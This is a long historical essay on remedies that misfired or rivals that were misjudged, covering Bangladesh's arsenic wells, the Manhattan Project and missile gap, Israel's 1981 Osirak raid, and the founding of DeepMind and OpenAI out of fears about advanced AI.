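Deep wells could have reduced both dangers if they had been built before most families were asked to switch. The World Bank approved $32.4 million for the arsenic emergency in 1998. At $800 each, that would have bought about 40,000 deep wells, or one for every 500 people then thought to be drinking water above the national limit. Testing, transport and failed drilling would have taken some of the money, and some villages had no suitable deep water, but such a programme was still feasible. Testers could have gone ahead of the drillers to find the worst wells, and told families to switch at once if a safe source was a minute or two away.

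Families without a safe source nearby would have had to keep drinking arsenic for some years. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that, in such places, at least young children might be better off drinking from the contaminated shallow well. The 2025 results make a delay easier to defend for adults too, because people who had been drinking arsenic for years still had much lower mortality once they stopped. Some people would have died because of a delay, especially where arsenic levels were very high, so those villages should have received deep wells first.

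Deep wells would have solved only part of the problem. *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a programme that built them in rural communities. The programme reduced people's exposure to arsenic but not to faecal contamination. An earlier account of the programme, *Access to safe drinking water*, reports that the typical household was only 1.6 minutes' walk from its new well. Yet 34% of the new wells tested positive for faecal contamination, compared with 46% of other tubewells in the same communities. The deep groundwater was clean, so the germs must have entered through the pump or from shallow water leaking into the well.

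## The atomic bomb, the missile gap and races against rivals who were not racing

The advice about peanuts and wells went wrong because officials misjudged what their remedies would do. The physicists who warned the American government about atomic bombs in 1939 misjudged a rival instead. They were right that a bomb was possible and that German scientists had a head start. They pressed the United States to work on a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany never made a serious attempt.

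In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield compares this story to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. Belfield argues that in both cases alarmed experts persuaded the United States to race against a rival who wasn't racing, which brought dangerous weapons into the world years early. The essay is meant to caution people working on AI, who might one day call for a similar race against China.

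### From Einstein's letter to the British report

In the winter of 1938–9 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that neutrons can split a uranium nucleus. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. He now feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, and asked Albert Einstein, who knew the queen of Belgium, to warn the Belgians. By August 1939 the plan had become a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt.

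The letter was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future, but powerful bombs "much less certain", and thought they might be too heavy to carry by air. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and find money for experiments. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. These facts showed that Germany was interested in uranium, but they were weak evidence that it would build a bomb.

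Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the message to the White House on 11 October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee. Over the next few months the government approved only $6,000 for experiments, according to HistoryNet. By early 1941, the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon (Wellerstein, 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*).

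Physicists in Britain were more confident. In the spring of 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a fairly small mass of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would explode. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. The *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee expected the material for a first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943.

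A draft reached Washington in July 1941, and on 9 October Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's scientific work for the war, summarised the findings for Roosevelt. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* explains that Roosevelt approved only research and development at this meeting, so that Bush could find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, though people often treat the meeting as the decision to build one. Roosevelt gave a tentative go-ahead on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The army took over that summer, and the work became known as the Manhattan Project.

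### What Germany was doing

By January 1942 the German army was giving up its uranium project. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), the army's head of research told the institutes involved two days before Pearl Harbor that he could justify their work only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. After a conference on 16 December, about five weeks before Roosevelt's go-ahead, the army decided to cut the project's funding sharply and return it to a civilian research council. Belfield dates the German decision to June 1942, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. But *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes that meeting as only confirming the project's low priority.

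The physicists told Speer that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and Germany needed its materials and workers elsewhere. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) compare the German project with what the Manhattan Project required and conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few bombs made from plutonium, an element that forms in nuclear reactors, might just have been possible by 1944, but only if Germany had started a large, well-organised programme by about mid-1940. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on uranium research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

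Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the project, considers the American and German work comparable until the summer of 1942, and thinks the Germans made as much progress as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues object that nobody in Germany had properly worked out how a bomb would function. Both sides agree that Germany never began the enormous industrial effort a bomb required. If Walker is right about the early years, though, American and British physicists had good reason in 1940 and 1941 to fear that Germany was as far along as they were.

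### What the Allies learned, and who left

Some early evidence suggested that Germany wasn't racing. In the first years of the war, Peierls read German physics journals and found no sign of a crash programme. The physicists Germany would have needed for a bomb were still publishing on other subjects, including cosmic rays. Lustig, writing for the American Physical Society, finds good evidence that Paul Rosbaud, a German science editor, told British intelligence in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, though British intelligence has never released the details. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes a stronger claim, that by the summer of 1942 Britain knew the German work was still experimental and failed to tell the Americans. One of its main pieces of evidence is that a Norwegian plant was sending heavy water, which some reactors need, to just two German addresses.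 That fits a small research project but couldn't rule out secret work elsewhere.

German physicists could also have been pretending to be behind. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned of this in March 1944 after examining a newly published German paper that suggested its authors knew little. Firmer evidence came from the Alsos Mission, an American team that searched for German nuclear work as the Allied armies advanced. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts.

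The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He left Los Alamos that December and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Belfield, following a memoir by the nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg, calls him the only scientist to resign because there was no German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls the reasons that colleagues with similar worries gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers had forbidden him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate among his colleagues.

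Szilard instead tried to limit how the bomb was used. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, he and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Harry Truman not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

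### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel of experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, later recalled secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

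A few hundred missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. The analysts took this danger so seriously that Ellsberg, in his late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect it.

In 1961, according to Ellsberg, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union never had more deployed ICBMs than the United States during the supposed gap. Forecasters had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people had treated those estimates as the number it probably would build.

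Some people had reasons to encourage belief in the forecast. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* describes how John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. Army and navy officials doubted the high numbers but had little influence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to look as if he was winning the race, and he contributed to the American analysts' mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

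They had made a similar mistake about bombers. Belfield notes that between 1954 and 1957 American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

Soviet leaders misjudged the United States in much the same way. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soviet officials believed that American scientists were ahead in genetics and assumed that the United States would cheat, so they broke the agreement and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield attributes the programme to this fear "at least in part", but gives little evidence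 about how much the fear mattered. Officials who wanted the weapons anyway could have used it as a justification. The case does show that a country can stop racing and announce it without convincing its rival.

### How much earlier the weapons came

Belfield argues that the United States would not have sprinted to build the bomb without the scientists' advocacy, and that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by "perhaps a decade". The world might also have been safer by the time a later bomb arrived. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

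Einstein's letter probably made little difference. The museum's history calls it vital, but Wellerstein points out that its main result was a committee that failed to persuade officials to build a bomb. The decisive push came from Britain two years later, and he doubts that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without it. This weakens the case against Einstein more than it weakens Belfield's argument, because the people who persuaded Washington in 1941 were also scientists.

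But the British scientists had other reasons for wanting a bomb. Their report mentioned German efforts to obtain heavy water, but said it was unlikely to have much immediate value in war. They recommended a bomb mainly because they expected it to produce "decisive results in the war". They also argued that even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. Officials could have accepted that argument even if they had known that Germany had no programme.

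Belfield replies that the other major powers, including Britain, thought a bomb would cost too much and arrive too late. Britain is a poor example, since the MAUD Committee had recommended giving the work the highest priority. Still, fear of Germany made the American project more urgent in early 1942 and brought in scientists who might otherwise have stayed away. This fear probably sped up the bomb's development, though nobody can say by how much.

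The claim of a ten-year delay is harder to defend. At its wartime peak the project cost about 0.4% of American national income in a year, and Belfield doubts that a peacetime government would have paid so much. But a peacetime project could have been much cheaper, because the Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once to save time. Popp and colleagues estimate that the uranium bomb took two-thirds of its money and labour. By the end of 1945 the plutonium works had cost about $390 million and Los Alamos $74 million, together less than a quarter of the project's $2 billion. A government working more slowly could have tried plutonium first. It might not have known in advance that plutonium would be cheaper, but it could have started with small experiments, and scientists in several countries already understood the basic physics.

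Much of the benefit Belfield hopes for depends on the length of the delay, and a short delay could have been more dangerous than none. Joseph Stalin, whose distrust helped defeat early proposals for international control of nuclear weapons, died in March 1953. If the first bomb had come in 1955, a new Soviet leadership might have agreed to limits, but a bomb in 1950 would have arrived during Stalin's rule and perhaps in the middle of the Korean War. Leaders would also have had to decide whether to use it without the example of Hiroshima.

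Belfield has a better argument about the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and it caught up so quickly largely because its spies had stolen secrets from the Manhattan Project. People who had wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler therefore helped Stalin get it sooner. This is the strongest reason to suspect a sign error, but it has to be weighed against any part the bomb played in shortening the war with Japan, which historians still dispute.

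Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. Belfield's own timeline counts against the claim about development. The United States attempted its first ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report. It had a successful test in November 1958 and an operational missile in September 1959. Even without the missile gap, engineers who were already launching missiles in 1957 would probably have finished one before 1964.

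The panic could more plausibly have increased the number of missiles, perhaps by a lot. The Soviet Union did not begin its own large build-up until several years later. It may have been responding to the American missiles, in which case the United States helped cause the race it had feared. But if Soviet leaders were always going to build more once they had better rockets, the American build-up mattered much less. Belfield's evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

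Belfield also suspects that the way the United States corrected its mistake did some harm. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech that let the Soviet Union know American officials now knew how few missiles it had. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation. The Soviet Union soon tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Belfield thinks the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, by making Kennedy seem reckless and uninterested in agreements.

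Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales, and accepts that they don't establish whether governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them. American officials underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, records that at the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take twenty years, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

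### Starting and continuing

Starting the Manhattan Project was a reasonable bet, whatever harm the project did. In the 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Christian Ruhl restated the warning about mistaken races but still judged that American scientists were "surely right" to support the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany.

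The earlier formula shows why a fairly small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify starting work on an American one. An American bomb would bring nuclear weapons into the world early whether or not Germany was building one, so the harm c, which a remedy does when the danger is absent, was large. But a Nazi monopoly could have been far worse. Suppose preventing it was worth 20 times c, and an American bomb was certain to prevent it. Starting was then a good bet if the chance of a German bomb was above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the American bomb had only an even chance of preventing the monopoly, and would do the same harm c when it failed, the threshold would rise to about 10%. These figures are invented, but someone who believed in 1941 that German physicists were level with the Americans could reasonably have put the chance of a German bomb above 10%.

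By November 1944 that chance was close to zero, so the original argument for the bomb no longer held. Anyone who wanted to continue now had to justify it by what the bomb would do to Japan, or by its value after the war. Some people already had such aims. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

There was a serious case for continuing. American soldiers were still dying in the Pacific, and much of the expensive construction was complete. The first large plutonium reactor had started in September, and the workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of the year. Stopping in late 1944 would have achieved less than never starting, because thousands of people already knew much of what they needed to build a bomb, and Soviet spies had been collecting their secrets.

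But these were new reasons, and the people building the bomb had little chance to debate them. Wellerstein describes the aim as changing gradually, from deterring Germany to striking first, so nobody had to announce a new purpose. Secrecy kept scientists like Rotblat from raising the question. The decision to continue may have been right, but the project's leaders had much weaker grounds for treating it as settled than they had for starting.

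Roosevelt's first approval covered research but required another decision before production, and in 1942 he could have made later stages depend on fresh evidence about Germany. Stopping on the early evidence would have been risky, because a mistake could have lost the Allies years they couldn't spare. But Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never read German journals systematically, which would have cost almost nothing compared with a reactor. The Allies could also reduce the danger more directly, without building the same weapon, as Norwegian commandos did when they sabotaged the heavy-water plant.

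The case for rushing to build missiles was weaker from the start. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and a successful surprise attack would have been catastrophic. But the army and navy had questioned the forecasts, which were mostly estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. The United States could also have protected its bombers more directly by spreading them over more airfields and keeping some ready to take off, whether or not it built more missiles.

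When the lower estimate arrived in 1961, officials classified it above top secret, and the United States did not slow its missile programme. Belfield suspects that stopping a sprint is harder than refusing to start one, because a large programme creates organisations and careers that depend on it. The people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme had the influence to keep it growing under Leonid Brezhnev, although Nixon managed to end the American one.

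## The 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Israel was right that Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons, but the reactor was a poor way to get them. Within about three months of the raid, he had started a secret programme to get them by other means.

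### Saddam's ambitions

Iraq's nuclear work began in the late 1950s, when it bought a research reactor from the Soviet Union. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (2011), an essay that draws on captured Iraqi records, describes how the work sped up after Saddam took over the country's atomic energy committee in 1973. Iraq then asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Osirak, which would make much less plutonium. That September, Saddam publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", as quoted in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005).

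Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later defected, reported that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. That would have broken Iraq's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons. People who knew the programme have accused Hamza of exaggerating and lying.

Israel had tried to stop the project before the raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) describes seven years of diplomacy and covert action. In the spring of 1979, Israel bombed the reactor's core while it was awaiting shipment in a French port, but only damaged it (Fields, 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Prime Minister Menachem Begin eventually chose an air strike. About half of the participants in the government's deliberations opposed it, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*.

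### What the reactor could make

Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, absorbs neutrons. Osirak's fuel was nearly all uranium-235, so to make much plutonium the Iraqis would have had to put extra uranium inside the reactor's core or surround the core with it. Osirak sat in a pool of ordinary water, and reactors of that kind have few neutrons to spare for making plutonium.

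Reiter collects several widely differing estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column below shows how long it would take to produce 5 kg at each rate, which is enough for a very sophisticated bomb. Iraq could probably have built only a cruder bomb, which needs more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, without a uranium blanket | 1 kg | 5 years |
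| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| CIA, with a uranium blanket | 10 kg | 6 months |

The CIA's two figures show how much depended on the blanket. The agency's analysts strongly believed that Iraq would struggle to build one unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were due to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used up extra fuel, which they could get only from France. Even Hamza, who at other times claimed that Iraq could have fooled the inspectors, conceded in 2003 that it "was difficult to cheat using that reactor."

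Inspection had weak points. In late 1980, after Iranian planes had bombed the site, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, though some French technicians stayed and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. The details of camera surveillance were still unsettled. Iraq's promise to admit French technicians ran only until 1989. Iraq would still have needed French fuel after that, but once it had spent eight years learning to run the reactor, it might have been willing to risk losing its supplier.

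The reactor's fuel was dangerous in itself. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235, which was pure enough for a bomb, although the amount was too small to make one. The French wanted to switch to a fuel called Caramel, with only 7% uranium-235, which nobody could use as the core of a bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor but left Iraq with the 12 kg. In 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb, and the plan depended on that uranium.

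### The secret programme

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives the most detailed account of what happened next, using Iraqi sources that earlier writers did not have. Her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Before the raid, she wrote, the search for a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). In an earlier article, reprinted in part in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011), she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or money set aside for nuclear weapons until June 1981, but had all three by September.

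In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to train its scientists. They would learn what they needed to run a bigger reactor, one better at making plutonium and free of inspection, if Iraq ever got one. Israel was therefore right that Osirak brought Iraq closer to a bomb, but wrong about how, and probably about how soon.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, came to run the secret programme. The regime had held him prisoner since 1979 because it suspected him of working with the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981 and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Those figures come from Hamza and Jafar, and Reiter does not say which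 years they refer to. They are good evidence that the programme became much larger, but some of the growth came long after the raid and may have had other causes.

Without Osirak, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which means separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. This is hard because the two are chemically the same and differ in weight by only about 1%. The Iraqis tried several methods, including powerful magnets and gas centrifuges, which spin the uranium very fast, but made little progress. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who spent whole days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. Saddam then put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge, and Kamil bought equipment from Germany and other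 countries.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 article describes Iraq as "on the threshold" of a weapons capability when war interrupted the work in 1991, but her 2016 article says Kamil was wrong to tell Saddam much the same thing in late 1990. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s, so it was still a few years from having them when the war began.

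### The case for the raid

Reiter doubts that the raid succeeded because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, France would have cut off the fuel if Iraq had cheated, and the attack may have made Saddam more committed to getting a bomb. His main opponent is Jeremy Tamsett, who argued in 2004 that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, a much harder route that it failed to complete before the 1991 war. France never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq began planning a secret one in 1985 but never got beyond theoretical studies. In June 1983, CIA analysts judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that the raid had set Iraq back significantly but probably had not changed its long-range ambitions. Ford thinks it bought Israel at least five to ten years.

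Amos Yadlin flew one of the eight planes and later headed Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine*, an article for the Israeli research institute INSS, he argues that later events extended the delay to Iraq's nuclear programme well beyond the time Iraq needed to repair the damage. Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed, and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled the secret programme. On this view, Israel needed only to keep Iraq from getting a bomb until something else stopped it, as the war and inspections did.

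Israel also had less room for error than its critics did. Reiter's argument depends on what inspectors and French officials would probably have done over many years, but a small country that could lose most of its people to a few bombs has reason to act even if the inspectors would very likely have succeeded. Saddam had stated his aim six years before the attack. Even without the raid, he might well have started a secret programme, using scientists trained through the Osirak project.

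This is a good case, but the 1991 war supports it less than Yadlin suggests. Reiter argues that Iraq wouldn't have had a bomb by 1991 even with the reactor, because its scientists hadn't solved several problems common to any bomb. For example, they couldn't yet make the shaped explosives that squeeze the core, or a bomb small enough for a plane or missile to carry. Thousands of people had failed to solve these problems, and without the raid far fewer would probably have been working on them. If Reiter is right, the war would have stopped Iraq in time whether or not Israel had bombed Osirak, so the delay caused by the raid made no difference. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, the secret programme would probably have given him a bomb within a few years.

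Waiting might also have got Israel some of what it wanted. François Mitterrand, who had become president of France only in May 1981, favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports than earlier French leaders had. By December his government had decided to supply any rebuilt reactor with only Caramel fuel. Some experts think the raid caused that decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence that it did. Begin could not have known what Mitterrand would do, and Israel saw the summer of 1981 as its last chance because it feared that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

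### Evidence that would separate delay from acceleration

To decide whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb, historians need to compare when Iraq would have had one after the raid, without the 1991 Gulf War, with when it would have had one if Israel had never attacked. The first date is fairly well established as the mid-1990s. The second depends on what Iraq was planning before June 1981, and the best evidence would be budgets, orders and staff lists from that time. Records of spending on enrichment or a hidden reactor would mean that the raid mostly redirected an existing programme, while records of only research and discussion would mean that it started one.

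Braut-Hegghammer's findings support the second answer, as do the accounts of two Iraqi scientists. Jafar's memoir says the search for weapons began with the bombing, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). His colleague Imad Khadduri says the same in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, and recalls that the raid made the scientists angry enough to work for the military. But both men have an obvious reason to describe their earlier work as peaceful, while Hamza, who wrote a book called *Saddam's Bombmaker*, had a reason to describe the earlier work as a weapons effort.

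The timing is stronger evidence that the raid prompted the secret programme, which began about three months later. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Saddam might have wanted a bomb for that reason too. Iraqi records show that in October 1981 he told advisers why he had expected the attack and why he wanted nuclear weapons. A similar record from the spring of 1981, before the raid, would be much stronger evidence.

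The raid could also have both delayed an Iraqi bomb and made one more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose that with inspectors present Iraq would have needed eight years to build a bomb, and outsiders would have had an 80% chance of noticing and stopping it. Suppose that in secret Iraq would have needed twelve years, but outsiders would have had only a 30% chance. Bombing the reactor would then have delayed a bomb by four years and raised the chance of Iraq eventually building one from 20% to 70%. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) quotes Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that the raid's effects were mixed, but that the most important one was to transform and intensify Iraq's efforts.

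### Why later warnings became harder to get

Saddam learned from the raid that a reactor in plain view was an easy target. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have looked like a confession. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. IAEA inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the real work continued elsewhere. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their factories and hide their heat. Secrecy slowed the scientists, but it also meant that no French technicians were there to report on them.

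The US State Department's intelligence branch warned in an assessment that the raid might have done more harm than good and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). When inspectors got in after the 1991 war, they were shocked by what they found. Israel had known in 1981 where the reactor was, who was building it and how much fuel it had, but ten years later outsiders, reassured in part by the wreckage at Osirak, knew far less about a much larger programme.

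Ford expects any later strike to achieve less than the Osirak raid did, because governments that want nuclear weapons now bury their facilities or build spares. Yadlin thinks the raid succeeded but agrees that Israel's enemies learned from it.

Not every target reacts as Iraq did. Syria, for example, did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with very little nuclear industry may decide that starting again costs too much, while one that can already make its own bomb fuel may speed up its program. Iraq was between the two, with trained scientists, plenty of oil money and a leader who now had a stronger motive.

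The raid might have worked better if other governments had followed it by investigating Iraq's nuclear purchases. During the 1980s Iraq bought uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and centrifuge technology from West Germany. The sellers' governments could have asked what Iraq wanted these for after Osirak was destroyed.

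## AI companies founded to make AI safe

Some of the people who worried earliest about advanced AI built it themselves, so that someone careful would be in charge of it. Three of today's leading AI companies were founded partly because of these fears: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind's owner, Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Critics say each new company made powerful AI arrive sooner and left less time to make it safe.

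The founders feared that people would lose control of machines more capable than themselves, or that whoever controlled such machines would have too much power. They saw well before most investors that AI would become very powerful. Nobody yet knows whether people will lose control of it, but the disagreement over these companies is mostly about whether building AI was a sensible response to those fears.

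### DeepMind and its sale to Google

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, at first wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people, and later became known for warning that they could destroy humanity. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey credits him with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and connecting the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's annual AI conference. According to LittleSis, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing.

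Hassabis had spent a year preparing to talk to Thiel about chess. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, according to Business Insider. General AI attracted him partly because it was unpopular. Few investors in 2010 took it seriously, so DeepMind might have struggled to replace his money.

Hassabis thought AI would be safest if the best researchers worked on it together in a single project. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Counterproductive Altruism*, DeepMind planned to get well ahead of everyone else and then use its lead to work on safety (Windows Central, *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*).

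A few years later Hassabis visited the rocket factory of Elon Musk, who hoped a settlement on Mars would preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided Hassabis might be right. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. *The control key* (2023) recounts that within weeks he described the company to Larry Page, one of Google's founders.

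Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. Musk had tried to buy it first, telling Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Musk's own conversation with Larry Page may have helped prompt Google's interest. If so, Musk's attempt to keep watch on DeepMind helped bring about the sale to Google that he had tried to prevent.

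Hassabis chose to sell DeepMind to Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power. The sale came with safeguards, including a safety board, which met once, at Musk's company SpaceX in August 2015. Musk dismissed it as "basically bullshit", according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*. Another condition of the sale was that the military could not use DeepMind's technology as it liked. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

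### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Musk had been discussing a rival to DeepMind for about three months before the safety board met. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

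The correspondence appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had been considering a public letter about regulation, and Altman suggested waiting to release it until the new lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

So the failed board meeting can't have been the origin of OpenAI, though it may have made Musk more determined. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then helped start a competitor.

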